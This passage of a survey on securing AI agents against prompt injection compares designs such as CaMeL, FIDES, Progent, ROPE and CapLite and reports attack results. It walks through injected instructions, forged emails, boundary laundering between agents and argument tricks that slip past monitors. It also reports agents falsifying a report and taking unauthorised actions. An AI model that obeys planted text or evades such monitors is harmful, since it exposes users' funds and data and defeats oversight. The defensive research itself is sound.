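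Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it and its defences rely on current language models. They propose six designs that deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This restriction also covers the agent's written answers, which could leak data through an embedded link or mislead another agent.

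### Fewer tools and a fixed plan

The simplest measure is to take tools away from the agent. This follows what security engineers call least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions its job requires. AgentDojo's tool filter applies this principle separately to each request.

In the action selector, the strictest of the six designs, the model translates a request into one of a few prepared actions and never reads what those actions return. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text planted in a web page or an email cannot reach such a model, but the model also cannot read text that a user needs it to use, such as an electricity bill.

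A plan-then-execute agent reads tool results, but it first writes a list of tool calls from the user's request alone, and the software then holds it to that list. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email one fixed address. A planted calendar entry could rewrite the body of the email but could not change the recipient or add another call. This restricts the agent more than the tool filter does, because a filtered agent may still use its remaining tools in any order and with any arguments.

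Such restrictions have to take effect early. Dongol compares three agents that give up their sending tool at different points. The first gives it up after reading an untrusted email and then a secret, so an injection in the email can make it send out the secret before it loses the tool. The second gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, and can still leak any private data it held from the start. Only the third, which gives up the tool before opening the email, is safe for every model behaviour that the theorem covers.

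### One model plans, another reads

Fixing the plan doesn't protect arguments that the agent must fill in from outside text. In 2023 Willison proposed handling that text with a second model. A privileged model, the planner, reads the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between them and stores the quarantined model's answers in variables. The planner can then have the software display a variable such as `$summary` to the user without its contents entering the planner's context.

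In Dongol's formal model of this pattern, an injection cannot add a tool call. It can only corrupt an answer, but a corrupted answer can still misdirect a call the planner meant to make. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw of this kind that researchers at Google DeepMind found in his own design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly asks the quarantined model for the address. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead, and the document goes to the attacker.

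One remedy is to narrow what the quarantined model can return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that collects this month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included in the collection, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice. A yes-or-no answer would not work for Bob's address, because the task requires the address itself.

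### Following a payment through CaMeL

CaMeL, which the DeepMind researchers published in 2025, keeps the two models and also records where every value came from. The planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and a purpose-built interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL and re-runs it on AgentDojo, describes two kinds of tag that the interpreter attaches to values. One records a value's sources, and the other records who may read it. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. For example, one of CaMeL's banking policies allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

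Suppose the user asks a CaMeL-style assistant to pay this week's electricity bill. An attacker has sent a forged bill that gives his own account number and also tells any AI reading it to email him the user's bank statement. One policy allows payments only to accounts the user has verified, and another allows emails only to trusted recipients. The planner might write this program:

```
bill    = find_email("electricity bill")
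account = ask_quarantined("account to pay", bill)
amount  = ask_quarantined("amount due", bill)
send_money(to=account, amount=amount)
```

1. The planner writes the program from the request alone, before anything has opened the inbox. The program contains no call that sends an email.
2. The interpreter finds the forged bill and tags its text as coming from the inbox.
3. The quarantined model reads the bill and, in the worst case, obeys all of it. Having no tools, it cannot send the bank statement. It can only return an answer, and the interpreter accepts nothing but an account number.
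4. The model returns the thief's account number. The interpreter stores it in `account` with the inbox tag.
5. The program reaches `send_money`. The policy finds an account that came from an email and is not on the verified list, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the user about it.

Rewording the bill changes none of this. The policy checks only the tool, the arguments and the tags, and the thief's number still comes from the inbox and is still missing from the list. New wording also can't add a call to the email tool, because the program was complete before either model read the bill.

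The attacker still has some influence. He can name a different verified payee, such as the user's landlord, or multiply the amount by ten, and the policy allows both payments. If the program contains a branch, such as paying a late fee when the bill is overdue, he can also choose which branch runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give as an example a stricter rule that blocks any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. This rule would stop the overpayment, but it would also block payment of every genuine bill whose amount appears only on the bill.

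CaMeL applies its policies while the program runs. CaMeLoT adds a check before the run by converting the program into a model of all its possible runs and searching them for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the offending sequence to the planner, which can try again before any tool has run. This method could express 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's tools. The other six depend at least partly on facts that emerge only at run time, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL's policies do not naturally express such rules because they judge one call at a time.

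### FIDES labels everything the model has read

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the dual-model pattern, but a FIDES planner chooses one call at a time, like an ordinary agent, instead of writing a whole program in advance. The software tracks labels as the planner works.

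Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, public or secret. Data made from several pieces takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted, and public ⊔ secret = secret,

where ⊔ means "combined with". A finer version replaces "secret" with a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

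The model's context has a label too. Nobody can tell which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so once the context includes one untrusted email, FIDES labels every later call the model writes as untrusted. One version of the Biba model, a set of rules from the 1970s for protecting data against improper changes, uses the same idea. A program that reads low-integrity data drops to that integrity level and may no longer alter anything above it.

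Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. The second, a confidentiality policy, allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is permitted to read the data. The confidentiality policy alone would not prevent an injection from triggering calls, but it would limit where the user's data could end up.

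With these rules alone, an assistant could do very little after opening its inbox. FIDES therefore moves untrusted fields into variables and leaves trusted ones in view, so the planner might receive an email's timestamp but only a variable name in place of the body. If the planner needs information about the hidden text, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the type of the answer. For a request such as "add any meeting my latest emails ask for", it first queries whether there is a meeting request, yes or no. The answer is one bit, and a policy may allow the planner to read it and still act. An attacker can make the answer wrong, and so cause or prevent a calendar entry, but one bit cannot contain an instruction. Ten such answers could lead the planner to at most 1,024 different courses of action, while free text has no such limit.

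Many useful answers need more than one bit but less than free text. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model turn untrusted documentation into a strictly formatted description, for example one that limits names to 30 characters. Willison wondered in his commentary whether a creative attacker could still fit a harmful suggestion into 30 characters.

Costa and colleagues prove that their labels prevent explicit flows, in which secret data itself reaches a place where an attacker can read it. The proof does not cover implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of action reveals something about the data. If an assistant visits a public website only when the user's balance exceeds £10,000, the site's owner learns something about the balance even though the assistant never sent it. Preventing all implicit flows would mean forbidding almost every call that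 outsiders can see once the agent has read anything secret.

### Progent writes a rule for each call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

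A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Proposals can be dangerous, because by then the model may have read an attacker's text. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A logic solver, which is ordinary software and not a language model, checks whether a proposal would allow any new calls. A proposal that would allow even one needs approval.

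In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to expand, and someone has to approve the expansion. When the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the injection also causes the policy-writing model to propose allowing the call, the proposal still has to go to the approver.

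The set of permitted calls can therefore never grow without approval, but the strength of that guarantee depends on the approver. For their main benchmark tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who accepts every expansion, so the low attack success they report is due to the policy-writing model's behavior and not the solver's check. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that malicious tool results could lead the update step to loosen the limits. Refusing every expansion would make the guarantee complete, but the agent could then find Alice's list and be unable to act on it.

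The scope of an approval also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the approval permits the next use of the sending tool for any message. If the model follows a planted instruction before it sends the reply, it can use the approval to send private data to the attacker. The monitor then blocks the user's own reply because the approval has already been used. Tying the approval to the exact text of the reply prevents this.

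Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent's rules refer to the values of arguments, not to where those values came from. A rule that allows messages to Alice allows them whether the user or an attacker suggested writing to her.

### ROPE asks where an argument came from

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, combine a checkpoint like Progent's with a test of origin. One model reads everything and chooses its own steps. ROPE checks only the arguments through which an attacker could do harm, such as the payee of a transfer. Developers list these sensitive arguments once, with a default rule for each. For every new request, a separate model called the router reads only trusted input and may adjust the rules. ROPE trusts three kinds of text:

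- the user's request, together with her identity on the platform
- text from a source she named, provided the platform has verified the source, as a mail server can verify a sender's address
- her own records that outsiders cannot write to, such as a shop's log of her past orders

A rule about origin accepts values from the request alone, from the request and the named sources, or from the request and her records. If *m* is such a rule and *C*(*m*) the collection of texts it accepts so far, the permitted values are

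Adm(*m*) = { *v* : *v* occurs whole in some text in *C*(*m*) }.

The whole domain must match, so a trusted email that mentions notevil.com does not permit a visit to evil.com. Ordinary code makes the comparison. It labels each text using the tool that returned it and the platform's stamp, never the text's description of itself.

Ma and colleagues prove that rewording untrusted text cannot change ROPE's decision on a given value. For that value, the decision depends only on the rules and the accepted texts. If two runs differ only in untrusted text, the router reads the same input in both, so the rules are the same. The accepted texts are also the same, because untrusted text is never added to them. The agent may still attempt different calls in response to the new wording, but each call has to pass the same test.

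CaMeL tracks a value through the program that produced it. ROPE only compares the finished value with trusted texts, so it can leave the agent free to change its plan, but it makes two kinds of mistake that full tracking would avoid. It rejects a correct value that the agent calculated from trusted figures if the result doesn't appear in any trusted text. And if a trusted email mentions two account numbers, an injection can steer the agent to the wrong one.

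The test does not apply to some arguments. The body of an email, for example, has to be free text, so ROPE cannot keep a phishing link out of a message to a colleague the user named.

The table applies each design to the electricity bill. The entries follow from the designs' rules and are not test results. This assumes that the bill is an email from a company the user named, with the account number in the body, and that Progent's first policy allows only reading.

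| Design | Pay the thief | Email him the bank statement | Overpay the company | Pay the genuine bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | Possible | Blocked | Possible | Yes |
| Two models, no origin check | Possible | Blocked | Possible | Yes |
| CaMeL, verified payees only | Blocked | Blocked | Possible | If the payee is verified |
| FIDES, all arguments trusted | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | No |
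| Progent | If approved | If approved | If approved | If approved |
| ROPE, payee checked but not amount | Blocked unless he controls the company's email | Blocked | Possible | Yes |

### What the guarantee says

Narisetty and colleagues describe all such checkpoints as versions of the reference monitor, which James Anderson defined in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. A language model is too large for people to verify, so ordinary code makes the final decision in these systems.

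In the notation used earlier, *S*(*u*, *x*) is the set of actions the system carries out for user task *u* and attacker text *x*. If *P*<sub>*u*</sub> is the policy for that task, the guarantee is that

for every *x* in *X*, *S*(*u*, *x*) ⊆ *A*(*P*<sub>*u*</sub>).

It follows that *R*(*u*) ⊆ *H*(*u*) ∩ *A*(*P*<sub>*u*</sub>), so an attacker can reach only the harmful actions that the policy permits. This holds even for texts that nobody has written yet, and however badly the model behaves.

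*R*(*u*) can be non-empty even when the guarantee holds, as the overpayment shows. The guarantee also covers only tool calls, not text, so a planted instruction that makes the assistant tell the user a false balance does not violate it. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such harms.

### What the guarantee assumes

The user's request has to be trustworthy because the system derives the plan or policy from it. If a user pastes a stranger's text into her request, an attacker who wrote that text can influence the plan or policy.

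The labels also have to be correct. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This is a fair way to test enforcement, but no real company has a list of the places where attackers will write. Their tests included a request to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner read the amounts, which counted as trusted, judged a large one suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, even though anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

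Labels can also become inaccurate while the agent works. If an assistant may add payees to the user's verified list, an attacker can send one email that gets his account added to the list and a second that gets the assistant to pay it. Ma and colleagues prove that ROPE's records stay trustworthy as long as every value the agent writes into them either comes from the platform or passes a check at least as strict as any later check that relies on the record.

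Even with perfect labels, the policy may permit too much. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain policies, which worries Willison, who says he still struggles with Amazon's permission system after two decades in application security. Models also make mistakes when given this job. Over 60 tasks, ROPE's router loosened two default rules when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and 67 on Gemini 3 Flash. Ma and colleagues therefore offer a setting that discards every change that loosens a default, so a poor router can make the agent less useful but not less safe.

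Every route to the outside world has to pass through the monitor. Dongol points out that this fails if the agent runs a browser the monitor doesn't control. Showing the user a reply can also send data out, if the reply loads an image from an attacker's server. An agent whose memory carries over to a new session may still hold the attacker's text after the software has restored its tools.

Finally, the monitor has to be sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that some features of Python, such as errors that redirect a program, make it hard to prove where information can flow. CaMeL's designers demonstrated that an attacker can leak information from their own system by triggering an error.

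Any of these assumptions can fail, but engineers can usually correct a mistake in a label, a policy or the monitor's code without retraining a model.

### Which tasks does an agent have to give up?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that security requires agents to stop solving arbitrary tasks. The later systems suggest that agents can give up less than the group's six designs imply. In one task that Ma and colleagues tested, the user asked the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a software repository. A plan fixed in advance cannot include steps that appear only in John's email. ROPE allowed those steps because the user had named John and the mail system could confirm that he was the sender.

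ROPE failed on a task much like the bill-paying assistant's. A user asked her agent to download an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The account number appeared only in the downloaded bill, and nothing on the platform could verify who had written it, so ROPE refused the payment even though there was no attack. It would have refused a thief's account number for the same reason, and no rule about origins could have distinguished the two numbers.

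Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks in which a consequential action must depend on untrusted text as the deepest open problem for these designs. Designers usually handle such tasks by having the system ask the user, who then has to judge details such as an account number herself.

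## Do privilege limits hold against adaptive attackers and a compromised model?

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had mostly looked strong against fixed attacks. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues objected that designers had tested privilege limits in much the same way. Progent's designers, for example, reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, but those attacks were older than Progent. An attacker can't get past a fixed rule by sounding harmless, so he must reach his goal through calls that the rule permits. Narisetty and colleagues complained that few people outside the design teams had checked how hard that is, but they did not predict that monitors would fail like the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

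### An attack on Progent's policy writer

Narisetty and colleagues attacked the language model that writes and updates Progent's policy. They presented the harmful action as a harmless, already authorised step, hoping the policy writer would permit it. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both agent and policy writer. They ran the test three times, using the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites with every injection task.

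| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that softening the command for the policy writer also made it less persuasive to the agent. The Workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, since the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks, so we can't infer from them how Progent would do on others. The test used only one attack template and one weak model, so it is slight evidence in Progent's favour.

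Other adaptive tests support the same conclusion. *Progent* reports that attacks on its own policy writer, running on GPT-4o, succeeded about 0.5 to 4.2 percent of the time. *AgentSys* (2026) describes a system that reads outside text in isolation and passes on only answers in a fixed format. On GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of a standard attack from 30.7 to 0.8 percent. A hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 1.4 percent of the time, and an automatically refined one 2.1 percent.

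AutoDojo's attacker, which revises its attacks, also had little success against systems of this kind, and none against CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues describe the attacker's success figures for Progent and DRIFT as lower bounds, because it practised on versions with a different auxiliary model from the one in the final test.

### Assuming that the model obeys the attacker

To do harm through a guarded agent, an attacker must persuade the model and find a harmful call that the policy permits. An attack can fail at either step, so a low success rate may have nothing to do with the monitor. This happened in preliminary tests for *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack whether or not the monitor was running.

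The remedy is to assume a compromised model, one that does whatever the attacker wants, and to send harmful calls straight to the monitor. In the notation used earlier, any of these calls that a sound monitor allows belongs to *H*(*u*) ∩ *A*(*P*<sub>*u*</sub>), the harmful actions that the policy permits. This is the most direct test of whether a mitigation has reduced the agent's authority, because the model's reluctance, including any from safety training, can no longer hide a gap in the policy.

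Fokou sent 280 harmful calls to the monitor, which blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate calls. A stricter setting blocked all 280 but also 18 legitimate ones. Fixed policy rules made only 43 of the 280 blocks, so most of the protection did not come from a firm limit on authority. A layer that combined pattern rules with a trained classifier made 163, a language model acting as judge made 73, and a simulated human made one.

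Fokou counts the classifier layer as deterministic, but a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can still misjudge a slightly different one. Some of the blocked actions may therefore get through in another form. Fokou also added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the final figures partly measure how well those rules fit these 280 cases.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a monitor that allows deletions only within the scope stated in a signed token. The monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and all 83 attempts to delete files outside a token's scope failed. But when the attack came through a component that held a valid token, it deleted files within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials. Leong describes this as a test that the code works as intended, not a measure of resistance to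 adaptive attackers, and has withdrawn several claims from the paper's first version.

### Two real models behind a monitor

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compared in-band defences with four monitors on 13 tasks. The agent had 12 simulated tools, including email, file deletion and controls for industrial equipment. A separate program judged whether each action matched what the user had authorised.

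The simplest monitor checks only whether a tool's name is on an allow-list. The second also checks the arguments naively, and the third hardens those checks against disguised values. The fourth, called capability-bound, permits only the specific calls the user's task needs and restricts where confidential data can go.

The measured results come from two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attack episodes for each model and defence.

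| Defence | 1.5B: model proposed attacker's call | 1.5B: attack succeeded | 7B: model proposed attacker's call | 7B: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool allow-list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
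| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Capability-bound monitor | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

With the capability-bound monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64 percent of episodes and the larger model in 84 percent. The monitor admitted the call in 1.3 and 7.7 percent of episodes, respectively. All 14 successful attacks came from one task, in which the user asked for a report on pressure readings and the injection made the agent falsify it. The policy permitted the report, and the monitor could not check whether it was true. Each model ran the task 12 times, so the larger model must have falsified the report every time and the smaller one twice. The monitor therefore determined which harm was possible, though how often it occurred still depended on the model's tendency to obey the injection.

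When there was no attack, the monitor also raised the share of tasks the smaller model completed from 50 to 71 percent. Without a monitor, that model took unauthorised actions of its own in 40 percent of those attack-free episodes.

The near-zero attack rates are partly a result of the experiment's design, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. The capability-bound policy permits exactly the actions that the judging program counts as authorised. A company would have to write its own policy and would make mistakes.

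The researchers' simulations assumed that in-band defences weaken with every attempt until they all fail, but one measured result contradicted this. For the real models, they estimated an attacker's chance of succeeding within ten tries by treating the tries as independent. The estimate was 91 percent on the smaller model and 85 percent on the larger when the defence was a warning in the prompt, but 38 and 0 percent with spotlighting and a detector.

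On the larger model, the detector did better than the best monitor because it also stopped the false report. However, both defences were tested only against fixed attack texts, and detectors have done much worse against attackers who revise their texts.

### Flaws in the monitor

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the monitors' code on 33 attack variants that would each do harm if executed. The tool allow-list allowed 27, the naive checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the capability-bound monitor 1. The variants used familiar tricks, such as adding an extra address to a list of recipients or giving a file path that leads outside a permitted folder.

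In the runs with real models, naive and hardened checks performed almost identically because the injected texts did not vary the form of the arguments. When a simulated attacker did vary the form, over as many as 25 attempts, the success rate was 85 percent against the naive checks and 31 percent against the hardened ones. A badly written monitor can therefore behave like a filter, leaving the harmful action available to anyone who finds a form of the arguments that it misses. In Leong's test, 34 of the attempts to delete files outside the permitted scope used symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A monitor that only compared the text of file paths would have allowed them.

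Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a fully compromised model that tried every stored attack in every variant. The capability-bound monitor let through at least one unauthorised action in 23 percent of episodes, but never a severe one, such as changing an equipment setting. The hardened checks let through an unauthorised action in 62 percent of episodes and a severe one in 8 percent. For the naive checks, the figures were 92 and 62 percent.

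*Agenra* (2026) points out that a correct monitor can't make up for a missing rule. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, dropping each policy rule with 20 percent probability raised the average harm done by a compromised model from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

Policies are especially hard to write for agents that work through a command line, where a single tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style check to such agents and tested both on five models. It found no clear change in the attack success rate in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, Progent raised the rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5 to 27.1 percent. The paper draws conclusions only about these adaptations, not the original systems.

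Their measure is also poorly suited to evaluating monitors. A language model judged each run and counted the agent as compromised if its reasoning adopted the attacker's goal, so an attack could count as successful even when the monitor blocked the command. Meta SecAlign, which instead changes whether the model obeys the attacker, cut attack success by 55 percent on one Llama model and 74 percent on another by the same measure. The judge's bias does not explain why Progent made Claude's results worse.

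### Can a human approver replace the monitor?

Aljumaily and colleagues tested this only in simulation, using assumptions about how a reviewer behaves. The simulated reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful calls at first and a smaller share as requests accumulate. In every episode without a monitor, a compromised model kept sending requests until the reviewer approved a severe action. With the effects of fatigue and repeated requests removed, this still happened in 93 percent of episodes. If a reviewer has a constant 10 percent chance of missing each harmful request, independently of the others, the chance of approving at least one is 65 percent after ten such requests and 93 percent after 25.

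The simulated reviewer helped more when it was placed behind the capability-bound monitor. Reviewing only the most severe calls added nothing, because the monitor had already blocked the harmful ones. Also reviewing milder calls whenever the agent had read untrusted text cut the share of episodes with an unauthorised action from 23 to 9 percent. A person might notice that a permitted report is false, which the monitor can't detect.

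Limiting requests also helped. When the software automatically refused every request after the first in an episode, the rate of severe actions without a monitor fell from 100 to 17 percent. With two requests allowed, the rate was 37 percent. These numbers depend on the invented reviewer, and real people may approve whatever appears on the screen.

### When the model writes its own policy

CaMeL, Progent and similar systems enforce something that a model wrote. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested what happens when the agent's own model writes it. The study ran 15 open models, most of them small, through 929 AgentDojo attack cases each, and every defence used the model being tested for all its roles.

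| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Models with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 15 |
| Progent | A policy for tool calls | 676 | 14 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned calls | 435 | 13 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a list of constraints | 214 | 11 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 3 |
| CapLite | A plan that fixed rules check | 0 | 0 |

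Progent still prevented about 70 percent of the attacks that worked on undefended agents. But its model-written policies let some attacks through on 14 of the 15 models and blocked 25 to 77 percent of the agents' attempts to change something. On Llama-3.1-8B, IPIGuard let 71 attacks through, compared with 33 that succeeded with no defence.

Bigger models did not write safer policies. With Qwen3-1.7B, 63 attacks succeeded without a defence and 28 with Progent. With Qwen3-32B, the numbers were 278 and 132, so Progent cut successful attacks by a little over half at either size.

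In CaMeL, a program determines what runs, and a bad program usually fails. With one model, 68 percent of episodes ended without a program that could run. Xu and colleagues say that such systems "fail closed", whereas systems whose models write permissions "fail open". Agents that fail at most tasks are also likely to fail at carrying out attacks, so some attack success rates of zero mean little. No attacks succeeded against DRIFT on four models, but those agents completed fewer than 10 percent of their tasks.

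A model can write a faulty access policy even when nobody is attacking it. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examined policies that a model had translated from written requirements. The model left out the ownership condition in 60 percent of the policies that needed one, and the status condition in 44 percent. In one typical error, a policy that should have given access only to "the assigned nurse" gave it to every nurse.

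Attackers gain more influence when the model revises its policy after reading outside text. The policy is then *P*(*u*, *x*), which depends on the attacker's text *x* as well as the user's task *u*. The monitor still guarantees that *S*(*u*, *x*) ⊆ *A*(*P*(*u*, *x*)), but across all the texts an attacker could plant, the system's actions are confined only to

⋃<sub>*x* in *X*</sub> *A*(*P*(*u*, *x*)).

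Nobody can work out how large that set is without knowing what the model would write in response to every possible text. The model may still obey a stranger, but now when it sets the agent's permissions rather than when it chooses the agent's actions. Progent's solver flags expansions of those permissions, which helps only if someone refuses the bad ones.

Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, takes control of permissions away from the model. Fixed rules classify each tool and argument from the tool's documentation. Before it reads any tool results, the model lists the actions it will take. Ordinary code then checks that every recipient, amount, account and web address exactly matches a value in the user's request, and asks the user to confirm any that doesn't.

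No attack succeeded against CapLite, including two kinds that the researchers designed to target it. Both the early plan and the check on arguments were necessary. On eight of the models, allowing the planner to add actions after reading tool results let through 53 of 7,432 attacks, and removing the check let through 106.

CapLite does not control the text of messages or of the agent's final answer. The 929 cases leave out 20 in which the attacker only wanted a sentence to appear in that answer, and Xu and colleagues show an example where CapLite's agent repeated the sentence. Under attack, agents using CapLite completed 29 percent of user tasks, compared with 50 percent for undefended agents.

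### CaMeL agents that call other agents

Companies increasingly split work among several agents, with one coordinating the rest. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that CaMeL's protection can fail in such a system even if every agent runs CaMeL correctly.

In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent retrieves the text, but neither its planner nor the coordinator's planner sees it. The coordinator then puts the summary into a message asking a third agent to notify Julie. The third agent treats this message as its user's request, so its planner reads the attacker's instruction and adds a step to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

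Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem among agents, known as the confused-deputy problem.

The fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction that the receiving planner sees and variables that it cannot read. The instruction must not depend on any tool's output, and everything else goes in the variables. The interpreter enforces the split and keeps the labels on the data.

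The researchers also divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

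Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The 0.2 percent average probably understates the danger because the benchmark's attacks, unlike the database example, were not written to exploit these handovers. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so its results don't show whether either version of CaMeL blocks attacks.

Like CaMeL, multi-CaMeL lets untrusted data determine which branch of a planned program runs. Its interpreter can also miss that a value depends on untrusted data when the dependence comes through a branch, so the code may not always enforce the split that the guarantee requires. The guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent, which excludes agents that message one another freely or share a memory.

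## Where do attacks go when one route is closed?

An attacker whose planted instructions no longer work may try something else, such as forging information the agent relies on. This shift is called displacement. Researchers often report new attacks that beat a defended agent, but these reports don't by themselves show displacement, because the attacks might have worked just as well before the defence was added.

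Suppose attackers try route *i* a total of *n*<sub>*i*</sub> times, succeed with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and do damage *d*<sub>*i*</sub> with each success. The expected harm is

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *n*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *d*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Closing route 1 brings *p*<sub>1</sub> close to zero. Displacement occurs if attackers then try another route *j* more often, which raises *n*<sub>*j*</sub>. A benchmark can't measure displacement, because the researchers decide how often to try each attack. It does measure *p*<sub>*j*</sub>, and comparing its values with and without the mitigation shows whether the weakness existed before the mitigation.

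Direct evidence of displacement would be a record of real attackers changing their methods, as they did when operating systems stopped running code planted in data areas. Without such a record, researchers could test every known route on the same agent, with and without the mitigation, and compare the total harm attackers could do. If the mitigation barely reduces that total, attackers who switch routes lose little. None of the studies below followed real attackers, and most tested one route at a time.

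### Forging data that the agent trusts

The mail service writes the sender field of every email that reaches the bill-paying assistant, and an attacker cannot change it. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues showed that an attacker may be able to fake a sender without changing that field. Tools return emails as structured records, in which punctuation separates the fields and the emails. An attacker can imitate that structure in the body of his own email, so that the model treats part of the body as a second email from someone the user trusts. The fake email need not contain a command. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on false data.

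They call this agent data injection. Let *I* be the instructions in the model's context, *D*<sub>T</sub> the trusted data, *D*<sub>U</sub> the untrusted data and *D*<sub>A</sub> the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *D*<sub>U</sub>. In a successful instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

*M*(*I*, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>)) ≈ *M*(*I* ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub>)),

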